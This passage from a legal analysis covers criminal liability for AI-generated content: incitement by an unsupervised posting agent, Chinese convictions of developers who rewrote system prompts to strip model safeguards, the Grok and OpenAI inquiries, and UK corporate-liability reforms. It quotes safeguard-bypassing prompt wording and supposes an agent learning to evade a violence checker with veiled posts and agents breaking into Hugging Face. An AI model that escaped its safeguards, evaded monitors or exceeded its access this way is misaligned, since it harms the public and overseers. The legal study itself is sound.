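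Henderson's conclusions about liability assume models that do not act on their own, but the agent on the war page does. The claim that the deployer is speaking through the agent is also weak, because the deployer chose a subject and an aim but none of the words. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social networks moderate posts, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company that hands its decisions to an AI tool has made an expressive choice. The readers' right, however, does not depend on anyone having chosen the words.

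A trial court considered whether a chatbot's output is speech in the case of a Florida teenager who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

If courts decide that an agent's output is not protected speech, *Brandenburg* would no longer prevent a legislature from making it a crime to recklessly let an agent publish calls to violence. Prosecutors could also use general offences that punish people for ignoring a danger. The Just Security guide discusses Marjorie Knoller of San Francisco, whose two huge dogs killed a neighbour. Knoller had ignored about 30 earlier incidents and several warnings, and the California Supreme Court held that consciously endangering life could make the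 killing murder. If a follower killed someone after reading the war page, a prosecutor might try to compare the agent with the dogs, but would have to prove that the post caused the death and that the deployer knew lives were at risk.

If an agent's posts count as speech, its call to murder may be nobody's crime because nobody intended violence, even though a human author could go to prison for the same words if they intended immediate violence. That is a reason to doubt that a test designed around speakers suits text without a speaker. But if machine-written text had no protection, the government could keep an agent's lawful criticism of a war from readers as easily as its calls to murder.

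### An American deployer and an English court

Suppose the deployer lives in Ohio and half expected the agent to call for attacks. Launching it is probably not an offence there. But many of the page's followers are in Britain, and section 17 of the *Terrorism Act 2006* extends the encouragement offence to acts committed abroad, so the deployer is probably guilty under English law.

An English court would have great difficulty bringing a deployer in the United States to trial. The extradition treaty between the United Kingdom and the United States covers only conduct that both countries punish with at least a year in prison, and recklessly encouraging terrorism is not an American crime. The deployer would mainly risk arrest when visiting London, where the police could act without American help.

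## Investigations and convictions over what machines did

If the police did arrest the American deployer in London, the trial would probably be the first over terrorist content that an AI agent had produced unprompted. Two searches in early December 2026, one of news sites and one of the wider web, found no conviction for this in any country. Both searches were in English, so they could have missed a case reported only in another language.

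Hall wrote in January 2024 that it is "hard to identify a person" who could be legally responsible when a chatbot's statements encourage terrorism, the Irish Examiner reported.

When AI features in a terrorism case, the defendant is usually the human who used it. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, counts at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 in *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026), which focuses mainly on attack planning rather than propaganda. In one such case, a Vienna court gave an 18-year-old Islamic State supporter a two-year sentence, eight months of it unsuspended. He had discussed making and storing explosives with ChatGPT, according to VOL.AT's *Two Years Imprisonment for Vienna IS Supporter*. As in Jaswant Singh Chail's case, the defendant was the chatbot's user.

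The closest cases about a machine's own output come from other areas of criminal law, and only the obscenity cases have led to convictions.

### The Alien Chat convictions

In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted two people of producing obscene articles for profit through Alien Chat, an app whose users talked to AI companions. It sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. They had connected the app to overseas language models without a security assessment or registration, according to Yicai Global's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*.

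Yangtse Evening Post's *Appeal verdict in "China's first pornography case against AI service providers"* (2026) reports the trial court's findings. The app went on sale in June 2023, and its operators promoted it by ranking the most popular characters and rewarding the users who wrote them. By the time the police stepped in, it had about 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000). The police took 12,495 conversation segments from 150 randomly chosen paying customers and classed 3,618 of them (29%), from 141 of the customers, as obscene. Paying customers may well have wanted different things from the other 92,000 users, so the figures are weak evidence about how those users used the app.

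The developers had not trained the model and controlled it mainly through its system prompt. HaystackID, a legal technology company, quotes wording from the prompts in the court documents: "explicit sexual content is allowed" and the model "can be unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". The trial court found that by writing and revising these instructions the pair had overcome the model's moral restrictions, so that it could keep producing obscene content for users.

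The two defendants had written the prompts, so the court could treat them as producers of the conversations and not just as sellers of access to somebody else's model. Telling the model that it could ignore the law was also good evidence that they had some idea of what it would do. The developers' review process covered only the characters' background stories, not what the characters went on to say.

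#### The expert evidence

The defence argued that the prompts were meant to make the conversations livelier and meet users' emotional needs. One defendant's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, said the foreign models were prone to explicit replies anyway. The defence asked for AI experts to testify and run experiments on whether the same prompts necessarily lead to pornographic output.

That request concerns causation. If the bare model, given a neutral prompt, had also produced obscene replies in about 29% of conversations, the developers' instructions would have made almost no difference. If it had produced hardly any, the instructions would explain nearly all of them. The useful experiment is therefore to test the model without the developers' prompts. Asking whether the prompts *necessarily* produce obscenity is much less useful, because a cause need not make its result inevitable, just as drunk driving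 causes collisions even though a drunk driver usually gets home without hitting anyone.

Even a result that favoured the defence would not have settled the case, because people who pick a model for its few restrictions and see what it writes have still chosen to supply that material.

The appeal court in Shanghai adjourned on 14 January 2026 to consider whether authoritative experts should explain the technology, and sat again in May. On 3 December 2026 it upheld both sentences but changed the offence to "producing and disseminating" obscene articles for profit, Liu (2026) reported for the Beijing News in *Appeal verdict in China's first case of AI developers jailed over pornography*. The ruling is final. Neither newspaper reported the court's reasons or whether any expert had testified.

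#### Producing or disseminating

The authorities had trouble throughout deciding what the crime was. According to Liu, the police detained one developer on suspicion of producing obscene articles. The prosecutors who approved the arrest added disseminating them and illegally using an information network. The indictment accused the developer only of disseminating. The trial court convicted the developer only of producing the articles, but the appeal court convicted on both producing and disseminating them.

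The Shanghai case raises a question close to the English argument about who publishes an agent's post. The courts convicted the developers of dissemination even though the conversations were private. Hall thinks a private conversation with a chatbot is not publication under the *Terrorism Act 2006*. Xu Hao, a Beijing lawyer whom HaystackID quotes, offers a possible justification for the convictions, that each chat may look private but the model and the platform are open to the public. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, questions why people who merely helped should answer for conversations when the users who took part do not.

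Chinese regulation made the prosecution's task easier. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that provide generative AI services bear the responsibilities of content producers. These rules are not a criminal statute, but an English prosecutor arguing that a developer "produced" a chatbot's words would have no similar rules to cite.

### The second Chinese case

A court in Yuyao, in eastern China, has explained its reasoning more fully, in a case reported by the state newspaper *Legal Daily* in *Developers jailed for "training" an AI model to produce obscene images for profit* (2026). A programmer surnamed Zheng, who had worked on AI at a large games company, came across a foreign pornographic chatbot in 2024 and decided to build one. Zheng and five others got around a general model's restrictions by rewriting its system prompts. They also wrote characters that steered users towards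 sexual conversations, and added image generation. From January 2025 the service produced more than 370,000 still and 6,000 moving images, and took in about $24,000.

The defendants argued that users had chosen the characters and typed the requests. The court answered that users could act only within the framework the defendants had built, that the defendants had substantive control over the output, and that their conduct had therefore directly caused it. All six received prison terms, ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and nobody appealed.

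Control of this kind cannot be enough by itself. Every chatbot company builds the framework within which its customers type, so each would count as the producer of everything its model writes. The Yuyao judgment is narrower because the defendants had worked persistently to defeat the model's safeguards. Zhu Zhanglin, the judge who handled the case, said that a general model is not in itself a criminal tool but that the defendants had turned it into one.

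Zhu also thought that sentences should reflect how widely the material spread, and should distinguish between mass production and images made on request. Software can produce thousands of pictures at a click, so Zhu would give raw totals less weight to some extent. An English court sentencing the deployer of a prolific agent would face the same problem, since a hundred posts from an agent may result from one human decision.

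Chinese courts acquit very few defendants, so these convictions are weak evidence that the same arguments would succeed in a contested trial elsewhere. They do show what evidence prosecutors considered worth taking to court.

### Grok in France and the United States

The French inquiry into Grok is closer to terrorist content because it concerns extremist statements that a chatbot posted in public. Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, the same month Paris prosecutors opened an investigation into X over its algorithms. That November, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau had been designed for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim among Holocaust deniers. Government ministers and human rights groups complained, and the Paris prosecutor's office confirmed that it had added the posts to its investigation. Disputing the Holocaust has been a crime in France since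 1990, punishable by up to a year in prison.

In February 2026 investigators searched X's offices in Paris. The prosecutor's office summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews that April, as the people who had managed the platform at the time. Such a summons is not a charge. By then the inquiry also covered sexual deepfakes and complicity in distributing images of child abuse. X denied wrongdoing and called the search political.

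France's rules on responsibility for publications could make this prosecution easier than an English one. Grok's reply had no human author, and nobody had settled its text before it appeared, so under these rules a prosecutor would turn to the producer of the service. The rules do not allow companies to be prosecuted for this kind of offence, which may be one reason investigators wanted to interview individuals. The prosecution would still have to prove intention. xAI attributed the July posts to a mistaken software change, which would be carelessness, so prosecutors would want evidence that somebody knew what Grok was likely to say and accepted it.

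American authorities have taken a different route over Grok's sexual images. In November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns both X and the former xAI. The states allege that executives removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" to win users, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). Virginia alleges that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". The states cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok posted about three million sexualised images in eight days, including 23,000 that showed children.

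The allegation is much like the one that led to prison sentences for the Alien Chat developers, but the American suits are civil. The states seek penalties, the return of profits and a ban on the practices, and do not have to prove anything beyond reasonable doubt.

Four months earlier, in July 2026, xAI had sued a South Carolina man for breaking its terms of service, alleging that he had engineered prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards and generate child sexual abuse material. The police had already arrested him on charges of sexually exploiting minors. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that no AI company is thought to have sued a user over its own system's output before. The company's claim and the states' claims could both be right, because a user may have had to get around one filter while the company had deliberately left out others.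 The man faces criminal charges, while in the American cases the company has so far faced only claims for money and court orders.

California's civil suit against OpenAI, which the Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026, alleges that inadequate safeguards made it foreseeable that the company's agents would break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

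In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI. A year earlier a gunman had killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. According to Sheppard, the gunman had asked ChatGPT that day how the country would react to a shooting at his university, when the student union was busiest, and how to use his gun. Uthmeier said that a person who had given the same answers would face a murder charge. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given widely available factual information and had not encouraged the attack.

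Florida has not made public any evidence like the Alien Chat prompts, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI told ChatGPT to help gunmen. The state subpoenaed the company's policies and training materials on users who threaten harm, which suggests that prosecutors were looking for a warning that somebody at the company had received and ignored.

Sheppard, a defence lawyer who writes mainly about California law, doubts that a charge against the developers would succeed, because they had no wish to help a murderer and could dispute whether the answers caused the deaths. American courts sometimes convict an accomplice of murder for "reckless indifference to human life", but that rule applies to people already taking part in another serious crime, such as a robbery, and answering questions is not one.

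Sheppard proposes letting prosecutors rely on the functional equivalent of a guilty mind when a chatbot has information that makes a crime highly foreseeable and helps anyway. That would remove the main obstacle, but only by dropping the requirement that a human was at fault. Sheppard accepts that the proposal doesn't settle whom a court would punish. In May 2026 the state was still considering whether to prosecute the company or its staff.

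### The Uber test car

Prosecutors have already had to choose between charging a company and charging the person supervising its machine. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to take over if something went wrong.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the crash, found fault with both Uber and Vasquez. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her, and its designers had made no allowance for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one. The agency nevertheless gave the probable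 cause as the inattention of Vasquez, who had been looking down towards a mobile phone for much of the journey.

In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the county prosecutor handling the case, announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

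Days before the crash, an Uber manager emailed executives to warn that the test cars were having too many accidents, but prosecutors did not charge the company. The case against Vasquez was simpler because it involved one person with one job and a record of what that person was doing instead. The decisions at Uber were spread among many people, each of whom could say that somebody else was responsible for safety. Vasquez, the only person charged, was at fault but had not designed any part of the system.

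### The shopping bot

The case most like the war page did not involve a language model. In 2014 the Swiss-based art duo !Mediengruppe Bitnik wrote Random Darknet Shopper, a program with $100 in bitcoin to spend each week on random items from an online black market. The program had the items posted to a gallery in St Gallen, which displayed them. It bought fake designer jeans, a cap with a hidden camera, and ten ecstasy pills.

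The artists had not asked for drugs and could not have known what would arrive in any given week. But they knew what kind of market they had sent the bot to, just as a deployer may know what kind of post an agent tends to write. The St Gallen prosecutor seized the work in January 2015, the day after the exhibition closed.

Three months later the prosecutor dropped the case, had the ecstasy destroyed, and returned everything else. According to the artists, the prosecutor reasoned that the public interest in the questions the work raised justified displaying the drugs, despite a small risk to others. The decision did not rest on the argument that the software had made the purchase. A deployer whose agent had called for murder to gain followers could hardly claim a similar public interest.

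The decision also leaves open the hardest question, which is whether the artists were responsible for an order they did not yet know the bot had placed. Nobody had to decide this because, by the time the pills were on show, the artists had opened the parcel and knew what was in it, like the deployer who has read the post on day seven.

### What prosecutors relied on

Written instructions have been the most damaging evidence so far. Both groups of Chinese defendants wrote down what they wanted the model to do, so the same document gave prosecutors evidence of both control and knowledge. The written instructions from the deployer of the war page told the agent only to build an audience, even in the version where the aim was incitement.

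Profit has mattered less than the publicity suggests. It is an element of the Chinese offence, so prosecutors there had to prove it regardless of what they thought of the defendants' motives. Sentences there were also not closely tied to earnings. Alien Chat earned about twenty times as much as the Yuyao service, but its main developer's sentence was only two months longer than the longest in Yuyao. In Virginia and Oregon, the alleged pursuit of profit explains why a company would want weak safeguards, so it is evidence that the choice was deliberate.

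None of these cases shows a warning alone leading to a charge. The manager's email at Uber did not lead to one, but the warnings there were about accidents in general and went to a large organisation. A warning to the deployer of the war page would be far more specific, with a copy of the criminal post attached, and would reach the one person who could stop the agent.

The person closest to the machine is also the easiest for the police to find. The page is in the deployer's name and the model's developer may be on another continent, so the deployer is likely to be the first suspect even if the evidence of fault is thin. In the Arizona case, the person closest to the machine had a phone streaming a television show. A deployer who launched the agent in good faith and had no warning would have done nothing comparable.

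## Laws that reach the company and the tool

Suppose the war page belongs to a media company with 200 staff instead of to one person, and a staff member launched the agent. A court can convict and fine a company, but a company has no mind of its own, so the prosecution needs a rule about whose state of mind counts as the company's. English law changed that rule in June 2026, which made companies much easier to prosecute, but only when someone senior was at fault.

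### From the directing mind to the senior manager

Under the old test, a company was guilty of a crime that requires fault only if the fault lay with its "directing mind and will", which usually meant the board and a few top executives. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1972), a shop advertised washing powder at a discount but charged a customer the full price because its manager had not checked the shelves. The House of Lords held that the manager was only an employee and that his failure was not Tesco's. The directors had set up a proper system of checks, so the company escaped conviction.

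The test favoured large companies because their directors are rarely close to an offence, whereas the owner of a corner shop is its directing mind and is often behind the till. In the Barclays case, the judge would not attribute even the chief executive's alleged dishonesty to the bank.

In 2023 Parliament added an easier test for holding companies criminally liable for economic crimes such as fraud. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends it to every offence from 29 June 2026. In *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, CMS expects this to increase legal risk in all industries. According to Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the section attracted few headlines and went through Parliament unchanged.

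Under section 250, if a senior manager commits an offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the company commits it too. A senior manager is an individual who plays a significant role in deciding how all or a substantial part of the company's activities are run, or in running them. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) explains that real influence matters more than job title. According to *Section 250* (Hargreaves, 2026), good procedures are no defence, so the checks that protected Tesco would not help a company whose senior manager had committed the offence.

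If social media is a substantial part of the media company's business, the person who runs it is probably a senior manager. If that person suspected that the agent might call for attacks and launched it anyway, both they and the company are guilty of encouraging terrorism. If a junior editor did the same without a senior manager's involvement, only the editor would be guilty. The agent could not be a senior manager even if it ran all the company's accounts, because the Act requires an individual, which in English law means a human being.

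Section 250 does not apply if all the conduct took place abroad and the company would not have committed an offence by doing the same thing itself. This gives foreign companies little protection, because the offence of encouraging terrorism applies worldwide. In theory, a manager in California could make an American company guilty under English law.

### Why a company still needs a guilty human

Section 250 attributes a person's guilt to a company, so somebody must be guilty first. Suppose an engineer at the media company knows that the agent's model sometimes produces violent text, an editor has noticed that the posts are getting angrier, and the head of social media knows only that the audience is growing. Together they know enough to see the danger, but none of them knows enough alone, so none of them is reckless and neither is the company.

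English courts faced a similar problem after a train crash at Southall, in west London, killed seven people in 1997. The Court of Appeal held in *Attorney General's Reference (No 2 of 1999)* that a company could not be guilty of manslaughter by gross negligence unless an identified human being was also guilty of it. Parliament responded with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, under which a jury can convict a company because of the way its senior management organised its activities, without finding any individual guilty.

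Terrorism law has no equivalent of the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. Parliament could create one, but the 2007 Act requires a death and a gross breach of a duty of care that the company owed to the victim, and a company has no general duty to protect strangers from what its readers might do. Parliament has also made it an offence for a company to fail to prevent bribery or fraud, with a defence for companies that had proper procedures. These offences still depend on a person connected with the company committing the bribery or fraud, and software cannot commit either.

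### Directors

Under section 18 of the *Terrorism Act 2006*, if a company commits an offence such as encouraging terrorism or disseminating a terrorist publication, any director, manager or similar officer who consented to it or connived at it is also guilty. Connivance means knowing what is going on and letting it continue.

Suppose the head of social media tells a finance director on day seven that the agent has called for attacks, and the director says to leave it running because the page is making money. If that reply makes the company guilty, the director is likely to be guilty as well. A director who never asked what the agent was doing is unlikely to be guilty, because section 18 does not cover neglect. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, by contrast, also punishes directors whose neglect led to the company's offence.

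Section 250 indirectly widens directors' liability under section 18. A director can be liable under that section only if the company is guilty, and section 250 makes companies guilty in more circumstances.

### Corporate guilt in the United States, Australia and Germany

American federal law has been harsher on companies since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), in which the Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction for illegal rebates paid by one of its managers. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), a company is guilty if any employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the employee is junior or disobeying orders. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), an appeals court upheld Hilton's conviction even though a hotel's purchasing agent had violated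 company policy and direct instructions by threatening to stop buying from a supplier.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. An appeals court allowed the jury to add together what different employees knew. This reasoning could help prosecutors when a company's engineer, editor and manager each knew part of the truth. However, other courts have been reluctant to apply it to intention, which incitement requires.

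A corporate terrorism conviction usually depends on whether people at the company acted knowingly. In 2022 the French cement company Lafarge pleaded guilty in New York to conspiring to provide material support to Islamic State and another banned group. Its executives had paid the groups to keep its plant in Syria running. The company agreed to pay about $778 million. An American company is unlikely to face such a charge just because an unsupervised agent praised a banned group without being instructed to.

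Australia's federal criminal code comes closest to recognising fault in the organisation itself. A court can attribute intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that authorised or permitted an offence. Prosecutors can prove that it did so by showing, for example, that its "corporate culture", which includes its policies and ordinary practices, encouraged or tolerated the breach. A media company that gave staff bonuses for angry posts and routinely ignored complaints about violent ones could fall within this rule, even if no senior manager knew about the AI agent. Prosecutors would still have to prove that an employee, agent or officer did the forbidden act. They have rarely relied on the rule.

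German law does not recognise corporate crime. The authorities can fine a company if one of its leaders commits an offence, or if the leaders fail to supervise the business and this allows someone to break the law. The fine for failed supervision is normally capped at €10 million, but it can go higher to take away what the company gained. In 2018 prosecutors in Braunschweig fined Volkswagen €1 billion over its rigged diesel engines, of which €5 million was punishment and the rest took away the company's gains. Failed supervision is a good description of what goes wrong when a company leaves an agent running, but the German rule also requires a person to have committed the underlying breach.

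### Offences aimed at the tool

Prosecutors can avoid many of these problems if making the tool is itself a crime. The offence doesn't depend on what the tool later does, so they don't have to show that software can publish anything or who knew what on day nine.

The main British example for software is section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which came into force in 2008. It criminalises making, adapting or supplying an article, which can be a program or data, with the intention that it be used for hacking or damaging computers. It also criminalises supplying an article in the belief that it is likely to be used this way, or obtaining one in order to use it. The maximum sentence is two years. In 2017 a court jailed Adam Mudd, who as a teenager had written a program called Titanium Stresser and sold access to it. Customers had used it in more than 1.7 million attacks on computers. The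 charges he admitted included a section 3A offence.

The rule about belief causes problems for tools that have legitimate uses. Security testers use much the same software as criminal hackers, and anyone who supplies it widely can expect some misuse. To address this, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance tells prosecutors to consider whether the article was made mainly for crime and whether people buy it through legitimate channels. Whether a seller is prosecuted therefore depends partly on prosecutors' discretion.

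Section 57 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* already makes it an offence to possess an article in circumstances that give rise to a reasonable suspicion that the person has it for a purpose connected with committing, preparing or instigating an act of terrorism. In *R v Zafar* (2008), the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of five young men who had collected extremist material, because the section requires a direct connection between the article and an act of terrorism. The offence could cover a model that someone keeps to help plan a bombing, but it is poorly suited to one that produces propaganda.

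### Hall's proposal

Hall recommended that the government consider a new tool offence modelled on section 3A, in which the forbidden purpose would be stirring up racial hatred, not terrorism.

This choice fits Hall's main worry, which is radicalisation by chatbot, because most of what a radicalising chatbot writes is not terrorist content. If the offence covered only programs designed to produce terrorist content, a defendant could say, often truthfully, that the program was meant to make users despise a group but not attack anyone. Stirring up racial hatred is already a crime under the Public Order Act 1986, so a tool offence would extend an existing idea without needing a new definition of extremism.

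The offence would still not cover a good deal of extremist material. Racial hatred in the 1986 Act means hatred of people because of their colour, race, nationality, or ethnic or national origins. A model's posts praising attacks on one nation's people in a war could be covered, but posts urging readers to attack politicians or oil companies would not be, however violent they were.

Hall objects to a broad version because it could catch the makers of general models, whose work he considers too remote from terrorism. Limiting the offence to people who intend the harm would not reliably protect these developers, because of the argument from virtual certainty. Copying section 3A's rule on belief would be worse for them, because a developer with millions of users must believe that some misuse is likely. The offence therefore has to depend on what the program was designed or adapted to do. In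 the war page example, this test would protect the developer and the company that built the agent software. It would catch the supporter of a banned group who trained a model on racist propaganda and gave it away as a marketing assistant.

The government replied in December 2025 with *Response to the 2023 annual report* (Mahmood, 2025). The then Home Secretary agreed that existing law generally covers people who intend to use generative AI for terrorism, and accepted that terrorism law is hard to apply to "upstream" people such as AI developers and data engineers. The government promised to consider the recommended offence as part of its wider plans for AI legislation, while also trying to encourage growth in the AI industry, but did not commit to creating the offence.

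### What the Crime and Policing Act makes criminal

The first opportunity came within months, but the only AI tools that Parliament singled out for new offences in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* were generators of sexual images. The table compares these offences with section 3A and with a clause on chatbots that the House of Lords passed but Parliament later dropped.

| Offence | What it covers | State of mind | Maximum prison term | In force |
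|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 3A | Making, adapting, supplying or obtaining articles for hacking and similar offences | Intention that someone will use the article for this, or, for suppliers, belief that it is likely | 2 years | Since 2008 |
| Crime and Policing Act 2026, section 72 | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a generator of child sexual abuse images | None stated, but possessors and suppliers have a defence if they prove they did not know or have cause to suspect what it was | 5 years | No date set by August 2026 |
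| Crime and Policing Act 2026, section 99 | Making, adapting or supplying a generator of fake intimate images | Whether a reasonable person would think it was for that use, with a defence of having taken all reasonable steps | 3 years | Since 29 June 2026 |
| Lords clause on chatbots | Creating or supplying a chatbot that promotes terrorism or violence | None stated | 5 years | Never enacted |

Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, both new offences cover programs and online services as well as physical objects. A Home Office factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes the offence on child abuse images as aimed at AI models "optimised" to create them. This suggests that the offence is aimed at specially adapted models rather than general ones that users have tricked.

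Section 99 is the more interesting precedent for AI agents because a person can be guilty without intending or foreseeing anything. It is enough that a reasonable person would conclude, from all the circumstances, that the tool was for making fake intimate images. The tool's advertising would often be enough to show this. Defendants have a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to stop people from making images of others without their consent, which would protect a developer that built proper safeguards.

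Extending this to terrorist content would be harder. A non-consensual intimate image is harmful in nearly every setting, and software can often recognise nudity. Whether a text encourages terrorism depends on the audience and the context. A novelist, a historian and a propagandist might all ask for the same speech by a fictional commander, so a developer could not easily tell which steps would be reasonable.

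The Act also lets ministers give authorised testers a defence to offences about child abuse and other obscene material, so they can check what a tool can produce. Any offence covering tools that produce extremist content would need a similar defence, or the researchers most likely to discover a dangerous model would be breaking the law by having it.

#### The chatbot offence that Parliament dropped

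The enacted Act contains no offence of making available a chatbot that produces certain forbidden content, although Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* (2026) and Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* both state that it creates one. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) treated the proposal as still before Parliament in June, by which time the Act was already law.

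The confusion comes from a group of amendments by Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns for children's safety online, which the Lords approved on 18 March 2026. One clause, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), did cover terrorism. The clause made it an offence to create or supply a chatbot that "produces language promoting, or tactics or target selection for, terrorist offences", or one that encourages activity that threatens public safety. Two further offences covered supplying a chatbot without assessing these risks, and making one public without acting on risks the provider had identified.

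The main offence was far too wide. It required no fault and no minimum amount of forbidden output, so one bad answer among billions could have made a developer a criminal. Courts presume that Parliament intends to require a guilty mind, and a judge might have read one into the clause, but nobody could have known beforehand which mental state the judge would require. The clause also defined a chatbot by its ability to respond to commands or hold conversations like a human, which describes the model behind the war page better than the agent that posts there. The offence of ignoring an identified risk was much more defensible, because it would have applied only to a developer who knew of a problem and did nothing.

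Kidron wanted the amendments partly so that somebody could be held responsible. She told the Lords that the police do not recognise a chatbot as a person, so a family whose child has been harmed has no perpetrator to pursue. The government replied that regulation would work better. On 14 April the policing minister, Sarah Jones, asked the Commons to reject the chatbot offences, according to Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). Two days later Kidron asked the Lords to insist on them. In that debate, recorded on another page of Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Hanson, for the government, said the disagreement was about "the most effective and enforceable way in practice". Kidron answered that the promised rules offered families no redress. She lost by 121 votes to 115, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

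### Regulating AI services

The government's alternative, section 248 of the Act, lets ministers amend the *Online Safety Act 2023* by regulations. The 2023 Act requires social networks and search engines to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, under the supervision of the regulator Ofcom. According to Osborne Clarke, the 2023 Act does not cover chatbots that let users interact only with the chatbot, do not search several websites, and do not generate pornography.

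Since 29 April 2026, ministers have been able to impose similar duties on any internet service capable of generating AI content, including services based abroad that have links to the UK. The duties can cover illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI to commit serious offences. Ministers can also give Ofcom powers over AI-generated terrorism content. They have not yet done either, and must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they publish draft regulations first.

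For the war page, regulation could apply to the model's developer and the supplier of the agent software, which can hardly be prosecuted. Ofcom would only have to prove that either company had failed to assess the risk or take suitable precautions, not that it had committed a crime. Penalties under the 2023 Act can be as high as 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, which would worry a large developer more than most criminal fines.

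The new power also allows ministers to change the rule on posts by bots, which currently depends on the inferred state of mind of whoever the platform assumes controls the bot. Content is illegal under the 2023 Act only if it amounts to an offence, and offences usually require fault. If no human had a guilty mind when an agent wrote a call to murder, a company could argue that the message was not illegal content. Regulations could close that gap by treating the message as if a person had written it with the necessary intention.

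People who want AI regulated have criticised how broad the power is. Kidron called the government's amendment "limitless in wording but uncertain in application", and officials had told her that they could not guarantee the final rules would cover all generative AI. Lorna Woods, a law professor at Essex University who advises the Online Safety Act Network, told Tech Policy Press in *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* that the change amounted to "a third of the Online Safety Act". Parliament can only accept or reject the regulations, not amend them. This limit is a serious objection where the rules concern speech, because a future government could use regulations to decide what AI models may write about a banned group, with little debate in Parliament.

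### Liability without fault

Some scholars want to change criminal law itself. Krook proposes making users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. The best argument for this is that current law rewards ignorance. A deployer who reads every post and notices the tone changing becomes aware of a risk, and may be reckless if they keep the agent running. A deployer who never looks faces less legal risk, though they are more dangerous to others. Strict liability would give both a reason to check.

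One reply concerns fair labelling, the principle that the name of an offence should tell the public what the offender did wrong. Encouraging terrorism is a harsh label for someone who carelessly set up a marketing tool. Terrorist offenders may also have to keep the police informed of details such as their address for up to 30 years, and the police can have extra powers to search and arrest them after release. Parliament could avoid both problems by creating a lesser offence with a plainer name, such as failing to supervise an automated account.

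Strict liability for publishing also discourages lawful speech. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the US Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know the books' contents. The judges reasoned that booksellers would sell only what they had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books too. Similarly, a small charity that used an agent to answer questions about a war might switch it off rather than risk liability for answers it had not checked. A defence of having taken all reasonable steps, like the one in section 99, would reduce this effect but not remove it.

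Another approach is civil liability, which can require compensation without a criminal conviction. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) rejects convicting AI systems themselves and recommends modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, together with wider civil liability. Civil liability without fault suits injuries better than propaganda, however. A child hurt by a household robot has medical bills, but if an agent praises a massacre and nobody acts on it, there may be no individual with a loss to claim.

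### Deterring the machine

Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *'Hard AI Crime'*, would leave criminal law as it is and add a separate system to deter the software. In their example, a trading agent learns to manipulate a market although its designers did their best to prevent this, so nobody deserves punishment. An agent that weighs gains against losses can count a penalty as a loss, even if it cannot feel guilt or shame, and so it will avoid the forbidden act if the penalty is large and likely enough.

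This is easiest to imagine where an agent has a numerical score to maximise, such as profit. On the war page, the designer could subtract heavily from the agent's audience score whenever a checking program flagged a post as violent. But the agent might then learn to write posts the checker misses, such as veiled calls to violence that its followers understand. An agent built on a language model may have no score to maximise, because it produces text from its training and instructions. Somebody also has to build the penalty in, and if the law requires this, the question is again what happens to a person who fails to do it.

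### Tracing blame through the system

*Operational Agency* proposes treating an AI system's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. Courts would infer intention from how strongly the system pursued goals, foresight from what it could predict, and care from its safety features. A diagram of each party's contribution would then help the court divide responsibility among the developer, anyone who fine-tuned the model, the deployer and the user.

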